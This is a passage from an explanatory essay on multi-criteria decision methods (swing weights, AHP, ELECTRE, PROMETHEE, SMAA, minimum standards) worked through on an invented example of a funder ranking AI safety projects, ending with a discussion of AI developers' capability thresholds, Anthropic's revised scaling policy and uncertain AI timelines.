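To set swing weights, the funder imagines a project that scores 0 on everything and asks which criterion she would most like to raise to 100. She picks misuse and rates that swing at 100. Raising loss of control from 0 to 100 seems 60% as valuable to her, and raising knowledge 40% as valuable. The ratings add up to 200, so dividing each by 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

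| Investment | Misuse × 0.5 | Loss of control × 0.3 | Knowledge × 0.2 | Total | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 35 | 12 | 12 | 59 | 56.7 |
| Security of model weights | 45 | 9 | 2 | 56 | 43.3 |
| Research fellowship | 30 | 10.5 | 10 | 50.5 | 48.3 |
| Interpretability | 5 | 24 | 18 | 47 | 60 |

Equal weights put interpretability first instead of last, just as adding the raw scores did, because they treat the three swings as worth the same. This funder denies that they are. (Equal weights have a better record in prediction, where there is a right answer to check them against.)

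The funder can test her ratings by combining swings. The ratings of 60 and 40 for the other two criteria add up to the 100 for misuse, so she should be indifferent between a project with full marks on misuse alone and one with full marks on both other criteria. If she clearly prefers the second project, at least one rating is wrong.

She should also compare the ratings with her other beliefs. If full marks on loss of control save 800,000 lives, her ratings of 100 for misuse and 60 for loss of control imply that full marks on misuse are worth about 1.3 million. If full marks on misuse save only 500 lives, full marks on loss of control are worth 300, equivalent to cutting the chance that everyone dies by about 1 in 27 million. Relative to misuse, the earlier conversion values loss of control about 2,700 times as highly as her swing weights do. She may have a good reason for the difference,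 such as doubts about the guesses behind the 800,000 or a fear of engineered pandemics. But she may also have rated the swings without a clear idea of what full marks stood for, and a rough calculation is a quick way to find out.

For a committee, the Department for Communities and Local Government recommends that members first agree on the largest swing, then each write down a rating for every other swing without discussion. The group then looks at the spread of ratings, the members with the highest and lowest explain their reasons, and everyone discusses them. The decision-maker, or a few people with a broad view, then set the final rating. Writing ratings down before the discussion keeps the first speaker from influencing them, but whoever is in charge can still decide the result.

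### People adjust too little for the range

Swing questions are meant to make people think about what the ends of each scale stand for, but they only partly succeed. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects experiments on how far people change a weight when the range of the scale changes. Several score this on an index where 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none. In a 1995 study by Fischer, people who rated importance directly scored 0.12, those who used swing weights 0.62, and those who stated trade-offs between 0.63 and 0.78. Two other studies found averages of 0.34.

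Monat illustrates the damage with a car buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $16,100, $16,000 and $15,900. If the most expensive car scores 0 for price and the cheapest scores 10, their totals are 3 and 7. The cheapest car wins, although it is the worst or joint worst on everything else, because the $200 difference in price carries 70% of the weight.

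Monat's remedy is to set the ends of each scale at the prices the buyer considers very good and very bad, whatever the cars on offer cost, and then to use plain importance weights. He suspects that swing weights on such a scale would correct for the range twice. Fixing the ends seems right, but the worry about correcting twice doesn't. A score measures only how far along the scale an option lies, so someone still has to judge what the whole scale is worth, which the weight represents. Fischer's results suggest that people hardly consider this when they rate importance. Fixed ends make the swing question harder, though, because the funder has to imagine a project better than any on her list.

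### How a losing project can change the winner

The invented scores have fixed ends. According to Monat, standard practice is to give the worst option on the list a 0 on each criterion and the best a 1. Suppose the funder discards the fellowship, which evaluations dominate, and rescales the other three projects like this. She then sets weights of 0.32, 0.48 and 0.20:

| Investment | Loss of control (0.32) | Misuse (0.48) | Knowledge (0.20) | Total |
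|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.549 |
| Interpretability | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.520 |
| Security of model weights | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.480 |

Now the security team withdraws its last-place proposal. With two projects left, the better one on each criterion gets 1 and the worse one gets 0. Interpretability wins with 0.32 + 0.20 = 0.52 to evaluations' 0.48, even though the withdrawal of a last-place proposal shouldn't affect the result.

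Removing weight security changed how much each point adds to the total, although the remaining projects and the weights stayed the same. The knowledge scale used to run from 10 to 90, so each original point added 0.20 ÷ 80 = 0.0025. It now runs from 60 to 90, so each point adds 0.20 ÷ 30 = 0.0067, about 2.7 times as much. A point on either of the other two criteria adds only a quarter to a third more than before. Interpretability's 30-point lead on knowledge therefore counts for much more than it did, although the funder never decided that it should.

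She could prevent the reversal by shrinking each weight in proportion to its scale. The weights would become 0.37, 0.52 and 0.11, and evaluations would stay ahead by 0.52 to 0.48. Fixing the ends of each scale is easier, because a withdrawal then leaves the scales unchanged and the weights need no correction.

Keeping the discarded fellowship on the list could have decided whether evaluations got the money, even though nobody should choose the fellowship over evaluations. Once the security team left the list, the fellowship's scores of 35 and 50 would have set the bottom of the scales for loss of control and knowledge, and evaluations would have won by 0.566 to 0.52.

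*Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* warns that rankings based on weighted averages depend on the scoring scales if the weights stay constant. For a related reason, relabelling the answers in the expert survey changed the order of the products of ratings. In simulations, *Scale dependence in weight and rate multicriteria decision methods* (2023) found that rankings become more sensitive to the scale as the number of criteria or options grows. This is therefore a greater concern for a funder with forty applications and eight criteria than for one with three of each.

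### The dispute over the analytic hierarchy process

The analytic hierarchy process, a popular method invented by Thomas Saaty, asks people to compare criteria two at a time in words. "Equally important" counts as 1, "moderately more important" as 3, "strongly" as 5, "very strongly" as 7 and "overwhelmingly" as 9, and the reverse comparison gets the reciprocal. Suppose the funder calls misuse moderately more important than loss of control and strongly more important than knowledge, and loss of control moderately more important than knowledge. The simplest way to turn these answers into weights takes the geometric mean of each criterion's comparisons, counting its comparison with itself as 1:

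- misuse: (1 × 3 × 5)^⅓ = 2.47
- loss of control: (⅓ × 1 × 3)^⅓ = 1
- knowledge: (⅕ × ⅓ × 1)^⅓ = 0.41

Dividing these by their sum gives weights of 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10. On the original scores, weight security now leads evaluations by 66 to 61. The criteria rank in the same order as under swing weighting, but "moderately" counts as three times as much, whereas her swing ratings made misuse only 1.7 times as valuable as loss of control.

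The Department for Communities and Local Government reports that users find the comparisons easy, but it lists serious objections from decision analysts. No theory connects the verbal judgements to the numbers assigned to them. If A counts 3 against B and B counts 5 against C, consistency requires A to count 15 against C, but the scale stops at 9. People also compare the criteria before anyone has set each criterion's range, so they can't know what they are comparing.

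The best-known objection is rank reversal, which Belton and Gear reported in 1983. The original form of the method scales the scores on each criterion to add up to 1, so each new option reduces the others' shares. With weights of 0.35 on loss of control, 0.45 on misuse and 0.20 on knowledge, evaluations rank first among the same three projects with 0.354, followed by interpretability with 0.326 and weight security with 0.321. If a second security team then submits a proposal identical to the weight security one, interpretability leads with 0.279 and evaluations fall to 0.270.

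Saaty replies that rankings sometimes should change when an option arrives. A new option may affect the weights of existing criteria without adding a new one, as happens with scarcity, and he says his method can handle both cases where ranks should hold and cases where they should change. He is right that such cases exist. If another foundation had just funded a large security programme, protection against misuse might be less scarce and deserve less weight. But in the example nobody has funded the second proposal, so it protects no model and gives the funder no reason to value misuse points less. If scarcity does change, she can alter the weights herself and explain why. A version of the process that rates each option separately, against weights fixed in advance, avoids the problem.

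### Testing disputed weights

Often the members of a committee agree on a method and still disagree about the numbers. The first thing to find out is whether their disagreement affects the choice. For the swing ratings of 100, 60 and 40, changing one rating at a time gives these limits:

| Criterion | Her rating | Evaluations lead between | Leader below that range | Leader above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
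| Misuse | 100 | 60 and 130 | interpretability | weight security |
| Loss of control | 60 | 0 and 120 | none | interpretability |
| Knowledge | 40 | 28 and 120 | weight security | interpretability |

Most of these ranges are wide. A member who rates loss of control at 110 instead of 60 would still fund evaluations. The weight on knowledge is closest to its limit, so the committee should spend its time on whether the swing in knowledge is worth 40 or 25.

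Changing one rating at a time can make a result look more robust than it is. Evaluations keep the lead if the rating for loss of control falls to 50 or the rating for knowledge falls to 30, but they tie with weight security if both ratings fall that far. For this reason, the Government Analysis Function advises analysts to vary inputs one at a time first, then in combination.

Members may also back the same project for different reasons. A second member might rate loss of control at 100, misuse at 90 and knowledge at 40, and so disagree about which swing is largest. Her totals are 55.2 for evaluations, 54.3 for interpretability and 50 for weight security, so she too would fund evaluations, though narrowly. The Department for Communities and Local Government therefore suggests using two or more sets of weights in parallel when a group can't agree on one. It adds that each side may lose little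 by accepting a second-best option. A member who insists on equal weights prefers interpretability, but by her own scoring she loses only 3.3 points if the committee picks evaluations, compared with 16.7 if it picks weight security.

The manual also claims that models with many criteria are "often remarkably insensitive" to scores and weights, because scores on different criteria tend to rise and fall together. AI safety projects may not fit that pattern. In the example, interpretability is strongest where weight security is weakest, so shifting weight between criteria changes the winner. The funder also can't assume that the scores are firmer than the weights, as the manual expects in many cases. At her original weights, raising weight security's misuse score by 6 points, from 90 to 96, would eliminate the lead that evaluations hold.

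### Using only part of the weights

The funder may be sure only of the order of the weights, with misuse highest, loss of control second and knowledge lowest. The possible weights then form a triangle. At one corner misuse has all the weight, at the next it shares the weight equally with loss of control, and at the third all three criteria have equal weight. Totals change in a straight line between any two sets of weights, so a project that leads a rival at every corner leads it everywhere in the triangle. Here weight security leads evaluations at the first two corners, by 90 to 70 and 60 to 55, but interpretability leads at the third, so the order alone doesn't settle the choice. A project that leads at none of the corners can still be best inside the triangle, as evaluations are at weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

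Rough limits can be more useful than an order. Suppose the committee agrees that misuse deserves between 40% and 50% of the weight, that knowledge deserves at least 20%, and that loss of control deserves at least as much as knowledge. The allowed weights now have four corners:

| Misuse, loss of control, knowledge | Evaluations | Interpretability | Security of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 59 | 47 | 56 |
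| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 60 | 47.5 | 55 |
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 56 | 54 | 50 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 58 | 55 | 48 |

Evaluations rank first at all four extreme sets of weights, so they rank first at every set within the limits, and the committee doesn't need to agree on exact weights.

Another approach uses a formula to fill in the missing numbers. *Surrogate Weight Research* surveys five decades of work on such formulas. Ward Edwards and Hutton Barron's version uses the centre of the triangle, where the criterion ranked *j*th out of *n* gets a weight of (1/*j* + … + 1/*n*) ÷ *n*. For three criteria, these weights are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. The Department for Communities and Local Government reports simulations in which the formula found the best option 75% to 85% of the time and lost only 2% of the total score on average when it did not.

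In the example, the formula picks weight security, with 64 points against 61 for evaluations. If the right weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that choice is wrong and loses the funder 3 of 59 points, or about 5%. The formula treated misuse as 5.5 times as valuable as knowledge. She would have said 2.5, and nothing in her ranking supports the larger figure. Such formulas are reasonable for cutting a long list to a short one, but a few limits she can honestly place on the weights seem better for the final choice.

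### Counting the weights that favour each project

In stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, the analyst draws many sets of weights at random instead of choosing one, ranks the projects under each set, and counts how often each project comes in each place. A project's acceptability is the share of sets that rank it first. The average of those sets represents the weights of a typical supporter of the project.

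If every set of weights is equally likely, the example gives:

| Investment | Share of weights that put it first | Supporters' average weights (misuse, loss of control, knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 59.9% | 0.17, 0.42, 0.41 |
| Evaluations | 21.3% | 0.48, 0.19, 0.33 |
| Security of model weights | 18.8% | 0.69, 0.22, 0.10 |
| Research fellowship | 0% | none |

Interpretability never ranks first when misuse has more than about 0.4 of the weight. That threshold may be more useful to a committee than the percentages, because members can judge whether they would give misuse more or less than that. Interpretability ranks last under 28% of weightings, while evaluations rank first or second under 99.7%. A committee that wants to avoid a choice some members consider terrible therefore has a good reason to prefer evaluations, even though interpretability ranks first most often.

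These shares are calculated as if the scores were exact. An analyst can draw the scores at random too, which would suit projects whose effects are mostly guesswork. In its manual, the Department doubts that varying scores and weights together is worthwhile, since the results will often overlap too much to separate the options. In AI safety, an unclear result may accurately reflect the uncertainty about the projects.

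Treating all weights as equally likely is itself a judgement about what to count as one criterion and where each scale ends. Changing either can change the results, even if the funder has learned nothing new about the projects and values them as she did before. Suppose she splits misuse into cyberattacks and biological attacks, and every project scores the same on both as it did on misuse. When weights are drawn for four criteria instead of three, the shares become 38.7% for weight security, 30.7% for evaluations and 30.6% for interpretability. If she instead keeps one misuse criterion but marks it out of 200, interpretability's share falls from 59.9% to 39.9%.

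The average of all possible weights is also one third for each criterion, so ranking the projects by their average total across the random draws gives the same order as equal weights. Interpretability comes first, with an average total of 60.

The assumption also discards what the funder does know. If she draws only weights that respect her order, with misuse weighted most heavily and knowledge least, weight security ranks first under 71% of them, evaluations under 28%, and interpretability, which had the most support under complete ignorance, under 1%. Acceptability shares are best read as describing who would support each project. They give the probability that a project is the right choice only if someone is prepared to defend the distribution the weights were drawn from.

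### Does stating a weight concede the trade-off?

A funder who rates the misuse swing at 100 and the loss-of-control swing at 60 has agreed that a gain of 60 points on misuse makes up for a drop of 100 points on loss of control. If she gives both criteria positive weights, she can't then say that the two don't trade off. In this sense, swing weighting assumes that benefits can compensate for one another and measures the rate, without testing the assumption.

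Some people can answer the first swing question but not the second. Someone who gives loss of control absolute priority can say which swing comes first, but there is no finite rate at which she would trade it for the others. Even a small positive weight on misuse misstates her view, because it implies that a large enough gain there would outweigh a tiny setback on loss of control. A weight of zero is also wrong, because if two projects did equally well against loss of control, she would prefer the one that reduced misuse more.

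Still, the concession is limited, because the ratings apply only between the ends of the scales, which here means within the difference that $10 million could make. A funder can accept a slightly higher chance of losing control in return for stopping several attacks, and still refuse any such trade where control would very probably be lost. She can also require a minimum score on each criterion before she weighs anything. A rating is evidence that she accepts a trade-off only if she was free to withhold it. A committee member who gives three numbers only because the form requires them has conceded very little, so the form should let her answer that no gain would be enough. Members who choose that answer need a method that allows a veto.

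## What if a gain on one criterion cannot make up for a loss on another?

A weighted sum can rule out an option under every possible set of weights, even if no other option dominates it. Suppose three projects score (100, 0), (0, 100) and (40, 40) on loss of control and misuse. If loss of control has a weight of *w* and misuse has a weight of 1 − *w*, the first project totals 100*w*, the second 100(1 − *w*) and the third 40. Whatever *w* is, one of the first two totals at least 50, so the third project never wins.

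Sometimes that is the right result. If the funder can split her money between the two specialised projects, and each does half as much good with half the money, she gets (50, 50), which dominates (40, 40). But many projects achieve little with half their funding.

She could also add the square roots of the scores instead of the scores themselves. With equal weights, the balanced project then totals 6.3 and the other two total 5 each. This suits a funder who thinks the first points on each criterion are worth the most, but not one who thinks no success on one criterion could make up for a bad enough failure on another.

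### ELECTRE on the invented example

The French operations researcher Bernard Roy developed ELECTRE in the 1960s for a consultancy whose staff had run into trouble with weighted sums. The name is a French acronym for "elimination and choice translating reality". The method compares options in pairs. One option outranks another if there is enough reason to call it at least as good and no strong reason against doing so.

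Bouyssou, in *Outranking Methods*, describes the oldest version, ELECTRE I. For option A to outrank option B, it must pass two tests:

1. **Concordance.** The criteria on which A scores at least as high as B must carry a large enough share of the total weight. Here the three criteria have equal weights and the threshold is 0.6, so A needs two of the three.
2. **Discordance.** A must not fall too far behind B on any criterion. Here a shortfall of 50 points or more is a veto, however well A does elsewhere.

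Of the twelve possible judgements in the example, six pass the first test:

| Judgement | Share of weight in favour | Largest shortfall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability over evaluations | 0.67 | 60 (misuse) | veto |
| Interpretability over weight security | 0.67 | 80 (misuse) | veto |
| Interpretability over the fellowship | 0.67 | 50 (misuse) | veto |
| Evaluations over weight security | 0.67 | 20 (misuse) | outranks |
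| Evaluations over the fellowship | 1.00 | none | outranks |
| Fellowship over weight security | 0.67 | 30 (misuse) | outranks |

Without the veto, interpretability would outrank the other three projects. The veto blocks those rankings, and none of the three outranks interpretability either, so the method classifies it as incomparable with all of them. This result depends on the reasons the funder has supplied, and it doesn't settle whether the projects are incomparable in the philosophical sense.

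ELECTRE I then produces a shortlist on which no project outranks another, and every project left off is outranked by at least one project on it. Here the shortlist is interpretability and evaluations. This eliminates weight security, which dominance could not do, but the funder still has to choose between the other two.

The weights in ELECTRE work like votes. Bouyssou stresses that they are not exchange rates, and that their exact values don't matter as long as the same groups of criteria form a majority. In the example, any threshold above one third and up to two thirds gives the same result. The weights also don't depend on the units of a scale. Marking misuse out of 200 put interpretability last when the funder added raw scores, but it has no effect in ELECTRE if she also doubles the veto threshold for misuse. She shouldn't use her swing weights as votes, because swing weights measure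 what a full scale is worth.

### Small differences and gradual vetoes

ELECTRE I counts a one-point lead as a full vote. Later versions let the funder set an indifference threshold, the largest difference on a criterion that she treats as a tie.

*Electre Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010) compares two options rated from 0 to 10 on four equally weighted criteria. The first scores 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4, and the second scores 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. The first has the higher weighted sum, 8.125 to 8.100, although it is 3.1 points behind on the last criterion. Raising the second option's 7.3 to 7.5 reverses the order. With an indifference threshold of 1 point, that change has no effect, because the options count as tied on the third criterion either way. With a veto threshold of 3 points, the first option can't outrank the second, because the gap on the last criterion is too large.

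With indifference thresholds, a method can treat A and B as equally good, and B and C as equally good, yet rank A above C. Suppose the funder in the invented example treats differences of up to 10 points as ties. Evaluations and the fellowship then outrank each other, so the method treats them as equally good, and it does the same for the fellowship and weight security. But it still ranks evaluations above weight security, which is 50 points behind on knowledge. Figueira, Roy and their colleagues see nothing wrong with this. They have a point, because several differences that are each too small to matter can add up to one that does.

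ELECTRE III also makes the veto gradual. It gives each judgement a credibility between 0 and 1, which starts at the concordance *c*. Each criterion has a discordance *d*, which is 0 until the shortfall reaches a preference threshold and then rises in a straight line to 1 at the veto threshold. A discordance no larger than *c* has no effect, and each larger one multiplies the credibility by (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *c*).

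Suppose the preference threshold is 20 points and the veto threshold is 70. Interpretability trails evaluations by 60 points on misuse, so the objection *d* is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8, and the credibility falls from 0.67 to 0.67 × 0.2 ÷ 0.33 = 0.4. Against the fellowship, the shortfall of 50 gives an objection of 0.6, which is smaller than *c*, so the credibility stays at 0.67. Against weight security, the credibility is zero. The funder then chooses the minimum credibility to require. *Differentially Private Rankings via Outranking Methods and Performance Data Aggregation* (2025) gives 0.5 to 1 as the common range. If the funder requires 0.6, interpretability outranks only the fellowship.

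### How PROMETHEE differs

PROMETHEE, which Jean-Pierre Brans introduced in 1982, also compares options in pairs but has no veto. It converts each lead on a criterion into a degree of preference from 0 to 1 and takes the weighted average over the criteria. Suppose the three criteria have equal weight, a lead of 50 points or more counts as 1, and smaller leads count in proportion. Interpretability leads evaluations by 40 points on loss of control and 30 on knowledge, so its degrees are 0.8 and 0.6 on those criteria and 0 on misuse, which average 0.47. Evaluations lead by 60 points on misuse alone, so their degrees are 1 on misuse and 0 on the other two, which average 0.33.

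Each project then gets two figures: its average preference over the other three, and their average preference over it.

| Investment | Preference over others | Others' preference over it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Evaluations | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Research fellowship | 0.21 | 0.31 | −0.10 |
| Security of model weights | 0.22 | 0.46 | −0.23 |

PROMETHEE II ranks the projects by the difference, which puts interpretability first. PROMETHEE I ranks one project above another only if it does at least as well on both figures and better on one. This leaves interpretability and evaluations unranked against each other, because interpretability has more in its favour but also more against it.

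PROMETHEE is thus partly compensatory. Interpretability's leads on other criteria offset its weakness on misuse, but its 80-point shortfall against weight security on misuse counts no more than a 50-point shortfall would. A funder who wants a complete ranking may find this a useful compromise, but anyone who considers a low misuse score disqualifying needs the veto. Figueira and colleagues think that PROMETHEE's way of measuring differences in preference is open to criticism and that no outranking method yet gives options convincing scores. They are not neutral, however, because they developed the rival method.

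### When majorities run in a circle

Counting criteria like votes has a problem that the marquis de Condorcet found in elections in the eighteenth century. Suppose three projects have these scores:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A beats B on criteria 1 and 3, B beats C on criteria 1 and 2, and C beats A on criteria 2 and 3. Whichever project the funder picks, two of the three criteria favour another. If the veto threshold is above 2, ELECTRE I produces the same cycle. It then merges the three projects into one before drawing up its shortlist, so it gives the funder no way to choose between them.

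If every ranking of three projects is equally likely on each of three criteria, the projects form a circle in 12 of 216 cases, or about 6%. Circles become more common with more projects and criteria. Figueira and colleagues cite a result by Gehrlein that the chance reaches 50% with 25 voters (criteria) and 11 candidates (projects). Real projects that score well on one criterion often score well on others, which should make circles rarer.

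A high enough concordance threshold prevents circles. If there are no ties, a criterion can support at most *k* − 1 of the steps in a circle of *k* projects, because supporting all of them would mean ranking a project above itself. At least one step therefore has support of no more than (*k* − 1) ÷ *k*. With four projects, a threshold above 0.75 rules out every circle. But with three equally weighted criteria, a threshold that high requires all three to agree, which is the same as requiring dominance.

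Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, from 1951, shows that no clever counting rule avoids the difficulty altogether. Suppose the funder knows only how each criterion ranks the projects, and there are at least three of them. She wants a rule that produces a complete and consistent ranking from any set of such orders and meets three conditions:

- If one project is ahead of another on every criterion, the rule ranks it higher.
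- The order of two projects depends only on how the criteria order those two.
- No single criterion settles every comparison on which it has a preference.

No rule meets all of these conditions. ELECTRE does not guarantee a complete and consistent ranking. Adding up each project's places on the criteria violates the second condition, because a third project can change how many places separate the other two. Giving one criterion strict priority violates the last one.

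The theorem doesn't apply to a weighted sum, because a weighted sum uses more information than the order of the options in each column. The funder must also be able to compare a difference in one column with a difference in another, so better measurement within each column isn't enough by itself. Her weights express that comparison. If she can't supply them, she should expect any method to leave some pairs unranked or to produce some other result that looks unreasonable.

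### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

Critics object that nothing makes 50 points the right veto threshold rather than 40 or 70. In the example, the choice changes the shortlist:

| Shortfall that triggers a veto | Shortlist |
|---|---|
| 20 points or less | interpretability, evaluations, weight security |
| 21 to 60 | interpretability, evaluations |
| 61 to 80 | interpretability, weight security |
| More than 80 | interpretability |

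The third row, with the veto at 70 points, gives a strange result. Interpretability outranks both evaluations and the fellowship, which removes them from the shortlist. They are the only projects that outrank weight security, so weight security returns. If the interpretability team withdrew, evaluations would return and weight security would drop out again. Figueira and colleagues accept that adding or removing options can produce such reversals in ELECTRE, and take them as a sign that the comparison wasn't robust. That is a fair warning to a committee, but it does little to help the security team, whose grant still depends on whether another team applied.

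Bouyssou replies that it makes little sense to look for the true thresholds, because the decision-maker is often a remote body, such as a state or a firm, without fully formed preferences. He treats the thresholds as a convention that helps people organise their judgements, and he wants other threshold values tested thoroughly before anyone makes a recommendation.

He also suggests a way to find a veto threshold. The funder imagines a project that beats its rival on every criterion but one, where it has nearly the worst possible score and the rival has nearly the best. If she still considers the project at least as good as its rival, that criterion needs no veto. Otherwise she narrows the gap on that criterion until she does, and sets the threshold slightly above the gap that remains. This makes the number much less arbitrary, since a committee can discuss a specific pair of projects.

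A more serious objection is that outranking hides how much of one benefit it gives up for another. Suppose one project scores 31 on loss of control, 70 on misuse and 11 on knowledge, and its rival scores 30, 90 and 10. Under ELECTRE I, the first project outranks its rival, even though it scores 20 points lower on misuse and only one point higher on each of the other criteria. It would still outrank its rival if it scored 49 points lower on misuse, but at the threshold of 50 points, no gain on the other criteria would be enough. Few funders would endorse both of these trade-offs if they saw them written down.

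An indifference threshold helps with the tiny leads. If differences of up to 10 points count as ties, ELECTRE rates the two projects as equally good, but it still ignores a 20-point gap. The better defence is that the objection assumes the points measure something. Figueira and colleagues designed the methods for scales that only give an order, or that are as different as noise, delay and beauty, where "20 points" may have no clear meaning. They recommend other methods when every criterion is quantitative, unless the decision-maker rejects full compensation or the data are poor. They also consider ELECTRE better suited to models with more than five criteria, so an example with three shows how it works but not where it is most useful.

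In AI safety, the case for a veto seems stronger than the case for counting votes. A funder may be quite sure she won't back a project that does almost nothing about one danger, and still want to know how much the remaining projects differ. She could apply the veto first and then use swing weights to compare the rest.

### Strict priority and minimum standards

Strict priority is the most extreme way to rule out compensation between criteria. The funder ranks projects on the most important criterion alone and looks at the next one only to break ties. A funder who puts loss of control first would therefore choose the earlier project with scores of 41, 10 and 10 over evaluations. A one-point lead decides the choice, although the scores are guesses that could easily be wrong by ten. Exact ties are rare, so the other criteria almost never count. Applied to a whole budget, strict priority leaves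 nothing for misuse as long as another dollar would reduce loss-of-control risk at all.

Treating small differences as ties to fix this problem can bring back circular rankings. Suppose the funder ignores differences of 5 points or less on loss of control, and three projects score (40, 50), (44, 30) and (48, 10) on loss of control and misuse. The first beats the second and the second beats the third, because each pair ties on loss of control and the winner scores higher on misuse. But the third beats the first, because their 8-point difference on loss of control is too large to count as a tie.

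A minimum standard avoids this by giving the criterion priority only up to a point, but it can still rule out an option with a higher overall score. With equal weights, requiring a misuse score of 20 rules out interpretability, which leads evaluations by 3.3 points. If the funder is unwilling to give up that lead, the standard is too high. A minimum also makes the difference between 19 and 20 decisive, while the difference between 20 and 60 has no effect on whether an option passes.

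Safety regulators make the cutoff less abrupt by adding a middle zone. Under the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) rule, some risks are intolerable whatever the benefit, some are low enough to accept, and operators must reduce those in between where reasonably practicable. Ziosi and colleagues report that for British nuclear plants, a risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

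Under British practice, operators in the middle zone should pay for a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a safeguard would cut the annual chance of one death from 5 in 100,000 to 2.5 in 100,000 for 40 years. It would prevent 0.001 deaths on average, worth $10,000 at $10 million a life. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the benefit, the operator must buy the safeguard at any price up to $100,000. This limit prevents a trivial gain from using up the whole budget, as it could under strict priority. ALARP still requires an exchange rate between money and safety in the middle zone, but the rate deliberately favours safety.

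### Capability thresholds as constraints on spending

AI developers have their own minimum standards, in the form of capability thresholds. These are levels of ability, such as being able to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, at which a developer has to take certain precautions. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers use these thresholds in two ways. In Meta's 2025 framework, reaching a threshold leads to decisions such as not releasing a model or stopping its development. In the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic, each higher threshold triggers specific safeguards.

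Both kinds can override a ranking of safety investments, because the developer must pay for the required safeguard before continuing, even if another project would do more good per dollar.

Capability thresholds are weaker because capability is only a proxy for risk. The nuclear limits refer to the chance of a death, whereas a capability threshold describes what a model can do and often leaves out who might misuse it and what defences exist. Ziosi and colleagues also find that developers often omit a safety margin for errors in their tests. A threshold can therefore force spending on a small danger or permit a large one. Developers also haven't settled whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable, which would amount to a veto. Some older industries allow an equal or greater reduction in another risk to make up for an unacceptable one.

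Anthropic once had an explicit constraint of this kind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as replacing a binary trigger with more flexible responses.

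Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) turns the constraint into a trade-off. Under the new policy, the company publishes regular reports on whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. A large enough benefit can now make up for a risk that would once have required a pause, but the policy does not specify how much benefit makes up for a given risk. When training could not continue without a safeguard, the safeguard was worth as much as the training, but managers can now compare its cost with the risk it removes and may decide to go ahead without it.

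Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic defends the change by pointing out that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a reasonable objection to a rule that binds only one company. But a company that compares its risk with its competitors' can always find that it adds little, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk may then rise without anyone noticing. The policy partly guards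 against this by requiring Anthropic to report absolute risk as well, and to get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust when comparisons with competitors play a major role in a decision to proceed.

Dropping a constraint can also damage trust if the company had promised to keep it. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outside observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. A constraint is useful to other people partly because they can plan around it, which is much harder if the company can drop the constraint when it becomes burdensome.

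*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in November 2026, after dropping the pledge, Anthropic still postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It was also moving more than 100 employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the step as a pause in general releases. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. A flexible policy can therefore lead to a large sacrifice, but the company itself chose its size and timing.

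Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants firmer rules for the whole industry. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, but proposes laws that include speed limits on using AI to build better AI. Nolan reports that Amodei suggests making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one, and that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. Such a law would set a minimum standard, and developers could not make up for failing to meet it with benefits elsewhere. It would also address Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge, at least in countries that enforced the law, because competitors would have to wait too.

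## How should a choice be made when the probabilities are unknown?

How much good a safety project does can depend on how fast AI develops. Interpretability research takes years to mature and may come too late if powerful systems arrive soon, whereas protecting model weights is useful immediately. A funder who knew the probability of fast progress could average over the possibilities, but forecasts made in 2026 differ by almost two decades. In July, the forecasting site Metaculus showed a date of October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median expert date of 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming such AI arrives before 2100.

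### Ranges of probability

Part of that gap comes from the definitions. But powerful AI has never arrived before, so no track record shows which forecasters to trust, and any exact probability would be partly arbitrary. In *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, Weirich calls a probability imprecise if no single number accurately characterises it.

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn holding 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is one third, but the chance of drawing black could be anything from zero to two thirds. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and also on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black explains both preferences, because the first requires it to be below one third and the second above.

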